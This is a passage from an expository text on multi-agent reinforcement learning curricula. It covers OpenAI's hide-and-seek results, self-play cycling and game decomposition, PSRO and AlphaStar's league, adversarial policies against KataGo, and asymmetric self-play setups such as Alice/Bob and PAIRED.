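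*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such surprises, describes two more exploits. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the precise angle that forced it through the wall and out of the game. In early versions, where the play area had no boundary, hiders always won by grabbing a movable wall and running backwards behind it forever.

That last exploit could have ended the curriculum almost at once, because neither team learns much from such a one-sided contest. The researchers fixed the problem by enclosing the play area and adding the penalty for leaving it. The order of strategies was implicit, but people had to remove a winning strategy before the later ones could appear.

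### What the sequence depended on

With the default settings, training reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, which took 34 hours. (The approximate timeline above puts it at about 110 million episodes, probably because it uses a different cut-off.) The network was small, with 1.6 million parameters, but each update used a batch of 64,000 ten-step chunks, equivalent to about 2,700 full games.

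Halving the batch size to 32,000 made training take more hours but barely changed the number of episodes needed. OpenAI reports that with batches of 16,000 or 8,000, agents did not reach ramp defence "in the allotted number of episodes", so they might have reached it with more training.

One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that successes are rare. If a seeker gets over a wall in one game out of 500, a batch of 64,000 chunks would contain about five such games, enough to stand out from chance. A batch of 8,000 would contain fewer than one on average, so most updates would include no example of the new skill.

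Fewer stages also appeared when Baker and colleagues made the environment less varied. In the full game, the team sizes, objects, walls and starting positions change from one episode to the next. This is domain randomization, which means training on tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution, with no ordering. With less of it, the agents sometimes settled on a simpler strategy, such as hiders running away with a box as a movable shield.

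Competition produced the sequence only within a narrow range of conditions, which the researchers had to find. Giving each agent its own lock, instead of one that its whole team could open, greatly increased the number of episodes needed, as did changing the minimum number of long boxes. Training also relied on a second network that estimated future reward from the full state of the game, including things the agent could not see. When this network had only the agent's own view, training stalled at ramp use.

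### Would curiosity have done the same?

To find out whether a novelty bonus could produce similar behaviour, Baker and colleagues trained agents in the same world with a count-based bonus and no opponents. They started the agents and objects in one quarter of the play area so that the agents had new areas to explore.

The results depended on what the program counted. When it counted only the positions of the boxes, agents learned to move around and regularly pushed boxes to new places. As the count expanded to include rotation and velocity, and then everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents moved less and the boxes moved much less. An RND bonus did only slightly better than counting everything the agents could observe.

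A simplified example shows why this can happen. Suppose the program divides the floor into 100 squares. If it counts only which square a box is in, the agent has to push the box to another square to find something new. If it also records ten possible angles and ten possible speeds, a single box has 10,000 states, and the agent can reach many of them by nudging the box within its square. Baker and colleagues conclude that in a complex world, someone would have to choose the interesting dimensions by hand, which self-play does not require.

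The comparison supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The drop in movement shows that the count-based agents interacted less with the boxes as the description grew, but it can't show that the hide-and-seek agents were more skilled, because movement is a poor measure of skill. A hider that pushes a box into a doorway and locks it does something useful with very little movement, while an agent that scatters boxes at random can move them much farther. OpenAI notes that total movement doesn't show which direction agents moved in. To judge skill, the researchers relied on watching the agents. They saw hide-and-seek agents build shelters and count-based agents push boxes around, apparently aimlessly.

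The count-based agents also had no reason to build a shelter, because nobody was looking for them. Hide-and-seek makes shelters valuable, but people chose that game, so human judgement went into the rules instead of the list of things to count. This may still be a good choice, since the rules work when someone adds objects to the world, while a hand-picked list may need revising.

### Five transfer tests

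Reward and movement reveal little about agents' progress, so Baker and colleagues proposed measuring it by how well the agents learn new tasks with the same kinds of objects. On five such tasks, they compared networks pretrained on hide-and-seek with networks pretrained on the count-based bonus and networks with random weights. For the object-counting task, they froze the network and trained only a small classifier on its memory. For the other four, they continued training the whole policy.

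| Test | What the agent had to do | Result of hide-and-seek pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall to the left or right, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based pretraining |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
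| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final reward as random weights, but slightly slower learning |

The last result is the most surprising, since hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were hard to adapt because they were "entangled" with the situations in which the agents had learned them. They suggest that the three improvements came from reusing the network's way of representing objects, while the other two tests would have required reusing the skills themselves. No experiment separates these two kinds of reuse, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

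The researchers also tested agents from different stages of the hide-and-seek sequence. Agents from later stages did better on the navigation tasks, which suggests better memory. Object counting improved and then got worse. Scores on the two building tasks had no clear relation to the agents' stage, though they should have risen from stage to stage if each new strategy had added to a general ability to handle objects. These tests therefore give little evidence that the sequence built up manipulation skills that agents could use elsewhere.

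### Three runs and a few replications

The main results come from three training runs with different random seeds. Even if all three went through every stage, the true success rate could be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level, because $0.37^3$ is about 0.05. The order of the stages is easier to believe than the success rate, since the payoffs give a reason to expect it. Baker and colleagues also saw agents learn to use tools in several variations of the experiment, including games with food.

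*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes the game's strategy space as "inherently bounded" and says agents are unlikely to develop more than six strategies unless the environment is changed. The experiment therefore shows a sequence of strategies that advances several times and then stops. The paper also suggests that self-play in a sufficiently complex world could lead to open-ended growth, but hide-and-seek can't test that.

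The closest replication is in *SRL* (2023), which describes a system for large-scale training. With the same environment, network and training settings, the system reproduced the first four stages, reaching ramp defence up to five times as fast as the original. The other training systems the team tried could not handle the scale. Doubling the size of the play area nearly doubled the training time on the same hardware. The paper does not report box surfing or the defence against it. The replication is not fully independent, because Yi Wu worked on both studies. Wu also co-wrote *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which reached all four stages of a simpler version with half the experience by choosing where episodes started.

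In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, a looser and less informative attempt, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) let the agents fly and replaced the ramps with windows and doors that hiders could block. They rewarded hiders for closing these openings and trained them on four hand-made levels of increasing difficulty. Hiders learned to shut themselves in, but without the levels they only learned to run away. The paper says this took 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million in the original, but the original figure is for episodes of 240 steps each. Because the reward and the levels both encouraged fort building, this result is weak evidence that competition alone would produce it.

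More independent runs may now be practical. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (2023), Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues rebuilt the game to run on a graphics processor at 1.9 million steps per second, about 270 times as fast as the open-source version. They estimate that the full sequence, which takes about 115 billion steps, would need roughly a day and a half on a single consumer graphics card. They based this estimate on the simulator's speed and some preliminary training experiments, without completing a full run.

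The most recent version, *AgentGarten* (2026), starts with a pretrained model, which controls one hider and one seeker. The agents see the world through generated images and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, they review the games and add written lessons to a playbook for the next round. Hiders built shelters by the fourth round and seekers used ramps by the tenth, within 50 games.

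That is the same order as in 2019, but *AgentGarten* cautions against using the two sets of numbers to compare learning efficiency directly. The 2019 agents had to discover from scratch that a ramp helps them get over a wall. A pretrained model already has this information from its training data and mainly has to work out how to use the ramp. That data may even include descriptions of the 2019 experiment, so the matching order is weak evidence that competition produced it.

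## When does competition go in circles, and what keeps it progressing?

The hide-and-seek agents stopped finding new strategies, but competing agents can also keep changing strategies forever without improving. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version to beat the one before. Version 1 always plays rock, version 2 paper, version 3 scissors, and version 4 rock again. Each new version always beats the one before, but version 301 plays rock, just as version 1 did.

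Competition can go in circles because the game is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, found similar cycling in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, but agents that trained against the latest opponent circled around it without settling on it.

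Forgetting can also cause cycles. In their manifesto, Leibo and colleagues point out that if a network forgets how to beat an old strategy, that strategy becomes worth using again. Some forgetting is harmless, though. AlphaGo Zero, for example, dropped standard sequences of moves in favour of new variations.

### Responding to the average opponent

In fictitious play, an idea from the 1950s, each new version trains against the whole history of past versions rather than just the latest, as if the opponent picked one of them at random. The table shows this process for rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and when two responses are equally good, the player switches to the new one.

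| Versions so far | Rock, paper, scissors | Best response | Its average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | Scissors | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | Rock | 0.17 |
| 10 | 4, 3, 3 | Paper | 0.10 |
| 100 | 34, 33, 33 | Paper | 0.01 |

The individual versions still cycle from rock to paper to scissors, but the mix of moves across the whole history approaches the equilibrium of a third each, and even the best response gains less and less against it. As Zhong and colleagues note, only this average converges. Version 100 alone still plays a single move and loses every game to the move that beats it, so a player has to draw from the whole history to get the benefit.

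### Splitting a game into two parts

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate real progress from going in circles. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the probability that agent $v$ beats agent $w$, minus one half. They proved that any such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part:

$$\phi(v,w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + c(v,w)$$

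Here $f$ gives each agent a rating, and the transitive part is the difference between two agents' ratings. The cyclic part $c$ averages zero for every agent across all opponents, so an agent's gains against some opponents cancel its losses against others.

Among three agents, A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 60%. If each agent's rating is its average win rate across all three agents minus 0.5, with play against itself counted as a 50% win rate, A is rated 0.1, B 0 and C −0.1.

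| Match | Result $\phi$ | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B against C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C against A | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

In a purely transitive game, an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them, so self-play makes progress. Taking a win over the latest version as a sign that the agent could also beat every earlier version relies on the game being transitive. In the example, a learner that moves from C to B to A raises its rating each time but ends up losing to C, the agent it started as.

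### What win rates and Elo ratings can hide

A win rate against the previous version is a poor measure of progress, since it stays at 100% throughout the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Elo ratings are based on games against more opponents, but the Elo formula calculates the chance of winning only from the difference between two ratings. If A is rated above B and B above C, then A is also expected to beat C, so a single rating per agent can't represent a cycle in which C beats A.

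Exploitability measures how much a best-responding opponent could win against a given strategy. For a strategy $\pi$ in a two-player zero-sum game, it is

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - u^*$$

where $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the opponent's average result and $u^*$ is what the opponent would get if both sides played the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, $u^*$ is 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the ten-version history above has 0.1, and an equal mixture has 0.

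A computer can calculate this exactly for small games, including some versions of poker. Go has too many possible positions (about $10^{172}$), so researchers train an opponent against the fixed strategy and measure how much the opponent wins. The result is a lower bound, because a better opponent might win more. If the trained opponent fails, the strategy may be sound, or the opponent may have been too weak to exploit it.

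### Do real games look like spinning tops?

Competing agents can be expected to go in circles more when a game has more strategies that beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies at that skill level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the lowest skill because few strategies lose to everything, wide in the middle because average players have many styles that counter one another, and narrow again near perfect play. If this is right, self-play should cycle most at middling skill and less as the agents get stronger.

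Czarnecki and colleagues proved that very long cycles exist. Suppose each player can send $n$ bits through their opening moves while either player can still win. The players can use those bits to exchange the numbers of their strategies, then play out whatever result a table assigns to that pair. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, so about $2^n$ strategies can form one cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000, so it has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These strategies are contrived, and the proof does not show that cycles get shorter among stronger strategies.

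The evidence for that comes from experiments on nine games, most of them small, such as Connect Four and Go on a three-by-three board. For most games, the researchers sampled about 1,000 agents, mainly search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. The StarCraft II agents came from AlphaStar's training. For each game, the researchers found the equilibrium among the agents, grouped the agents it used into a cluster, removed them and repeated the process with the rest. The largest clusters were among agents of middling strength, as predicted. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where non-transitivity was strongest in the middle of the ratings.

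Only the StarCraft II sample included agents trained to beat one particular strong player. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned about such gaps, because an agent that appears simply worse may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how many opponents a learner needs. They started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a critical size, which depended on the game, reached the strongest strategy in almost every experiment. One agent was enough in a purely transitive game, while no population was large enough in a purely cyclic one.

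### Mixing old opponents with new ones

The simplest remedy is to keep old versions of the agent and train against them, as Bansal and colleagues did with their wrestlers. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues measured the effect more clearly in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, their paper on the StarCraft II program AlphaStar. They compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setup with one map and one match-up. They measured strength by Elo against a set of test agents, and forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

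| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, with more games against difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against the latest version gives an Elo rating almost as high as the best method's, but the last column shows that these agents typically lost to at least one of their own past versions. Playing all past versions equally often reduced forgetting but slowed learning, because the agent spent many games on opponents it already beat almost every time.

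The program favors difficult opponents by giving each past version a weight of $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the learner's win rate against it and $p$ is a positive number. With $p = 2$, an opponent the learner beats 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.01, and one it beats 10% of the time gets 0.81. The learner's average win rate can rise while it still does badly against one opponent, but this rule keeps matching it with that opponent.

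Old opponents don't always help. In Patwa's card-game experiment, training against the current policy worked slightly better.

### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past version the same weight, even those that no sensible opponent would use. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which work out how much each version should count. The algorithm keeps a population of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

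1. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each move is a choice of policy, and compute a mixture of policies for each player, such as the Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a population that contains only rock is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper all the time, so the next policy is scissors. Once the population contains all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can gain against that mixture, so the process stops, whereas training against only the latest policy would have returned to rock and repeated the cycle.

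Self-play and fictitious play are special cases of PSRO. Self-play puts all the weight on the newest policy, and fictitious play spreads it equally across all policies so far. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the mixtures converge to a Nash equilibrium of the full game if the program computes exact equilibria in step 2 and exact best responses in step 3. A neural network finds only approximate best responses, so the guarantee does not strictly apply in practice. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) states that the theory centres on two-player zero-sum games and that its guarantees do not hold beyond them.

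Lanctot and colleagues tested a faster, approximate version of PSRO in laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a beam. They first trained pairs of agents in the ordinary way, with each treating the other as part of its environment, then matched agents from separate runs that differed only in their random seed. The average reward fell by 34.2% on the smallest map and 71.7% on the largest, because each agent had adapted to its own partner's habits. With the approximate PSRO, it fell by 5.5% and 15.0%. This problem did not arise in a version of the game where agents only collected apples.

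Results were more mixed in Leduc poker, which is played with a six-card deck. PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first, but a neural version of fictitious play eventually reduced it further. PSRO won more against fixed, weaker players, so the better method depended on whether the goal was to be hard for any opponent to exploit or to take advantage of opponents' mistakes.

Filling in the table of results also takes a lot of computation. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, the table has $K^n$ entries, so 100 policies each means 10,000 match-ups for two players and a million for three. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies simulating these games as the method's largest use of computation and proposes a version without them. A method that needs less computation could support larger populations, and the critical-size result suggests that the benefit comes from larger populations.

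### AlphaStar's league

PSRO trains every new policy to do well against a sensible mixture of opponents. AlphaStar's league also trains some agents just to find faults in others. It has three kinds of agent:

- Main agents are the ones the researchers want to keep. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players, with more games against difficult ones. The remaining 15% are against past opponents that exploit them or that they have forgotten how to beat.
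- Main exploiters try to beat the current main agents. If an exploiter wins less than 20% of the time, it may practise on earlier main agents instead. Once it beats all the main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the program saves a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting network.
- League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league. After the program saves a copy of one, it has a 25% chance of resetting it.

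An exploiter might rely on one surprise attack that a prepared opponent could easily stop, so it does not have to be a good all-round player. Once the program adds the attack to the league, the main agents have to learn to stop it. Resets keep the exploiters from turning into ordinary players.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters by adding one kind at a time. Their population measure compares whole leagues at equilibrium, so a higher score means a league is harder to exploit.

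| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Each exploiter is a separately trained agent, so the fuller leagues probably used more computation. The gain in the last column is still large compared with the change in Elo, as we would expect if exploiters mainly removed weaknesses.

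The full AlphaStar system trained 12 agents for 44 days and created almost 900 players. The equilibrium over all saved players gave most of its weight to recent ones, so newer strategies were generally replacing older ones and the league was not cycling. In ladder games played under an anonymous account, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these games do not directly measure how well someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

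Some of the variety also came from human data. The agents started by imitating human games, and training penalised them for straying too far from human play. In the simplified setup, removing all human data reduced the Elo rating from 1,540 to 149.

### Diversity that affects results

A population can contain many agents that play in much the same way. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called effective diversity, which counts a difference between agents only if it changes who wins:

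$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max\big(\phi(i,j),\, 0\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the equilibrium mixture, and $\phi$ is 1 for a certain win. For rock, paper and scissors, each share is 1/3 and there are three winning match-ups, so $d$ is $3 \times 1/9$, or 1/3. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves $d$ at 1/3. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium uses only that agent and $d$ is 0. Novelty search would reward an agent for losing in a new way, but losing in a new way doesn't increase $d$.

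The rectified Nash response algorithm raises effective diversity by training each agent in the Nash equilibrium against the opponents it already beats or ties with. For example, rock trains against scissors and becomes better at being rock. Training it against paper would make it more like scissors, so the population would become less varied if every agent trained against the opponents that beat it.

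Balduzzi and colleagues tested this in Colonel Blotto, where two players each divide 10 coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area, and in a similar continuous game. With the same number of training steps, rectified Nash response produced a stronger population than ordinary PSRO, fictitious play or self-play. Self-play came last when only its final agent counted, but when every agent it had produced counted, it slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO and fictitious play in Blotto. Part of the benefit of a population therefore comes from keeping old agents.

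Blotto is an extreme case. Czarnecki and colleagues found that its clusters keep growing as strategies get stronger, unlike those of games people usually play, so a diversity rule may help less in chess or Go. Balduzzi and colleagues also note that their method could fail if every agent has some weakness that no other agent shares, because the algorithm can then fill the population with specialists that each exploit only one opponent.

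Another option is to train several agents at once and match each with whichever current opponent is hardest for it. Zhong and colleagues reported that, per agent, this led to faster learning than training against the latest, best or a random past version, in games that included Gomoku and simulated sumo. However, training the extra agents takes more computation, and the proof that the method converges relies on assumptions that neural networks may not satisfy.

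### Groups that grow when they succeed

While the methods so far decide which opponents an agent meets, *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) changes how many it meets. The method is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that higher incomes led to larger populations. Each agent belongs to a species whose members share one policy network. Agents live on separate islands, each a copy of the same environment. If a species earns more reward on one island than on the others, more of its members start the next episode there.

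The program gives each species a weight $w_i$ for island $i$ and turns the weights into probabilities $\mu(i)$. After each episode it adjusts the weights to increase

$$\sum_i \mu(i)\,\big(\phi_i - \eta \log \mu(i)\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the species' average reward on that island. The second term, with strength $\eta$, keeps some members on less successful islands. The total number of individuals stays constant, so growth on one island means decline on another.

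A game called Clamity shows why crowding might help exploration. Each agent starts as a swimming larva and can settle at any time, becoming a clam that cannot move. It then collects food for the rest of the 250-step episode, unless its shell touches another clam's. Rich feeding spots lie more than ten steps away. A lone learner gets no food while swimming, so it learns to settle immediately and never finds them. As a successful population grows, settling at the starting point yields less food, and swimming away becomes worthwhile.

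In their manifesto, Leibo and colleagues report that the method escapes poor solutions where the best single-agent methods get stuck. This is exploration by exploitation, since no agent receives a bonus for novelty. The method also works outside zero-sum games and lets species specialise. However, the pressure depends on crowding making the easy solution worse, which Clamity's rules guarantee. The 2018 paper also notes that populations can oscillate endlessly instead of growing, so the method has no built-in protection against cycles.

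### Beating superhuman Go programs with bad Go

Self-play should work well in Go, because the best programs are far stronger than any human and the spinning-top hypothesis predicts little cycling at that level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time. They trained an adversary by rewarding it for beating a frozen copy of KataGo. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, so they used a designed curriculum that started with earlier versions and gradually increased how far KataGo searched ahead.

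The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers blocked that trick with a simple rule and trained again. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search, and 95.7% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It also won 72% of games against the unpatched program at 10 million positions per move. Training this adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

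The adversaries beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. This cycle spans nearly the whole range of skill, and Wang and colleagues present it as a challenge to the spinning-top view. A looser version of that view is still consistent with the result, because it only requires each group of strategies to do better as a group than those below it. But this does little to guarantee that a single strong agent will beat weaker ones, and self-play produces a single agent.

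KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without fixing this weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this is because two players of equal strength that reason in the same way have little incentive to try anything unusual. If both misjudge ring-shaped groups, neither will set out to create one to exploit the other's mistake, so the mistake never loses either player a game.

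### Attempts to close the gap

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. For the first, KataGo's developer had started a small share of self-play games from ring positions. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack KataGo and KataGo then learned to defend. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture.

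| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

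The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fourth row won only 4% of games once the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Most of the effective attacks were variations on the same ring, though the adversary with the 91% result instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

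Avoiding cycles does not ensure that an agent learns something that generalises. The nine-round contest did not go in circles, and both sides showed the usual signs of progress. With enough search, each defender could generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversaries could beat earlier defenders. Yet the defender learned to handle each particular ring without learning the general idea, which people can easily explain to a beginner.

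Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might discover and remove such weaknesses automatically, but they did not test it. The computation required would be an obstacle, since finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them. The transformer result makes the original network type an unlikely cause. Self-play remains a likely cause, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would avoid the problem.

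### Can competition build on its own discoveries?

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, argue that current multi-agent methods still fail at "compounding innovation", in which each discovery makes further ones possible. They cite the spinning-top results as evidence that two-player zero-sum games eventually stop giving agents new experiences. As players improve, the useful strategies shrink to a small set that beat one another in cycles. Population pressure is also limited, because competition alone often cannot lead agents to solutions that require cooperation.

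Hide-and-seek fits this account, since its strategies ran out after six stages, but the Go results fit it less well. KataGo still had something important to learn at a superhuman level, so its experience had narrowed before it had exhausted the game's useful strategies. A better way of finding opponents might have extended the curriculum. But nine rounds of newly trained opponents mostly produced new versions of one trick, rather than discoveries that build on one another.

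Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues expect more from games outside the two-player zero-sum case, where agents can form relationships, learn from one another and combine into larger groups that compete as units. They argue mainly from biology and human history. They acknowledge that imitation alone does not compound, because agents can only copy behaviour that already exists, and that cooperative systems trained so far tend to be brittle in new situations. PSRO's guarantees do not extend to these games, so researchers who move to them in search of endless novelty lose the best theoretical protection against going in circles.

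## What happens when one agent is rewarded for setting tasks for another?

An ordinary opponent makes the learner's task harder only as a side effect of trying to win. Researchers can also reward one agent for setting tasks, based on how another agent performs on them. This is the borderline case between designed and implicit curricula, because the setter has no measure of difficulty and learns which tasks are hard only from its reward.

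### Alice acts and Bob follows

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts for a while, for example by walking to a switch and turning on a light, and then chooses a "stop" action. In the "reverse" version, Bob must return everything to its starting state. In the "repeat" version, the program resets the environment and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped. The rewards depend on how long each of them took:

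$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\, t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B$$

Here $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the numbers of steps Alice and Bob took, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, Alice takes 5 steps to reach the light, and Bob needs 20. Alice's reward is 15 and Bob's is −20. Training then makes Alice more likely to set this task again and makes Bob faster at it. Once Bob also needs only 5 steps, Alice's reward falls to 0. Any task on which Bob is still slow now gives Alice a higher reward, so Alice has to find a new one.

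Alice's reward falls as she takes longer, which discourages needlessly long tasks. If an episode lasts at most 80 steps and Bob fails, the program sets $t_B$ to the remaining time, $80 - t_A$, so Alice earns $80 - 2t_A$. She earns 70 for a 5-step task that Bob fails, but only 20 for a 30-step one. Alice therefore earns most from the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do.

In the repeat version, every task is possible because Alice has just done it. The reverse version needs an environment in which actions can be undone. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version for a car that must climb out of a valley, because the reverse task of coasting back down is far easier than climbing up.

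They also argue that in a small, deterministic world, Bob takes the fastest route between any two states once he and Alice reach an equilibrium. If Bob were slower than necessary on some task, Alice could earn a positive reward by setting it, and Bob could then gain by learning the faster route. The argument assumes that Alice can switch directly to whichever task would earn her a reward. In practice, training changes her policy in small steps, so she may never try that task.

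### What Bob learned

The best evidence of an easy-to-hard order comes from a maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door. In one training run, Alice at first touched no objects, then one, and later two and three. A version of Alice that acted at random never touched more than one. With self-play, Bob learned to reach a flag behind the door much sooner than an agent that practised only that task.

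In a hallway of 25 positions, self-play worked about as well as a count bonus. Bob learned poorly there when Alice acted at random, because she never set him long journeys. In a StarCraft task that required mining minerals, building a barracks and training soldiers, self-play beat a count bonus. These comparisons include only practice on the final task and leave out the steps spent on self-play. In one experiment with a simulated swimming worm, self-play took up three quarters of all steps, so needing less practice on the final task did not necessarily mean using less experience overall.

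Training the same worm exposed a weakness in Alice's reward. Alice came to prefer one direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way. The reward does not favour variety, because Alice can earn as much reward by repeating one task that reliably slows Bob down as by setting a hundred different ones. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest training several Alices and keeping their policies different.

### A robot arm with a demonstrator

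*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a simulated robot arm at a table. Alice moves objects, and their final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Alice earns 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails, with a penalty for leaving objects outside the arm's reach or the camera's view. The reward no longer depends on how long each agent takes. A time-based reward gave very similar results, so the pressure towards short tasks was not essential here.

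After training with one or two blocks, Bob could push, flip, lift and stack them to match goals the researchers had set aside for testing. An agent that trained directly on a mixture of those four tasks made no progress. A hand-designed curriculum that gradually moved the goals farther away taught the arm only to push and flip a single block, and combining all the hand-designed curricula still failed to teach lifting or stacking.

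However, whenever Bob failed to reach a goal, the program also trained Bob to imitate the actions Alice had used to reach it. Without imitation, Bob solved none of the test tasks, even though Alice was still setting goals. The agents with hand-designed curricula had no demonstrations to copy, so the comparison does not show that Alice's ordering of goals was better than theirs.

The goals got harder as training went on. With two blocks, Bob failed more often at goals set by later versions of Alice, and later versions of Bob solved more of the goals set by any given Alice. After a larger run with up to ten objects and 256 graphics processors per policy, Bob could complete some unfamiliar tasks, such as setting a table, but had trouble with rolling balls and with stacks of more than three blocks. All the experiments were in simulation because Bob has to start from exactly the same arrangement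 as Alice.

### Why a hostile setter builds impossible tasks

Alice can rearrange an environment but cannot build a new one. A setter that places the walls, start and goal of a maze has many more tasks to choose from, but unlike Alice, it doesn't have to solve a task before setting it. If its reward is the negative of the learner's return, it does best by walling in the goal, so the learner fails every time and has nothing to learn from.

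Domain randomization, which would scatter the walls at random, avoids this incentive but rarely produces a structured maze. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed an alternative called PAIRED. It trains two students, a protagonist and an antagonist, in the same mazes. The setter and the antagonist both earn the difference between the students' returns, and the protagonist earns the negative of that amount:

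$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

Here $\theta$ describes the maze, $\pi^P$ and $\pi^A$ are the protagonist's and antagonist's policies, and $U$ is a student's return. True regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the protagonist's return, so the antagonist's return is used as a substitute for the best achievable one.

Suppose a student earns more for reaching the goal sooner and nothing for failing. Four mazes might give these results:

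| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Setter's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long detour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

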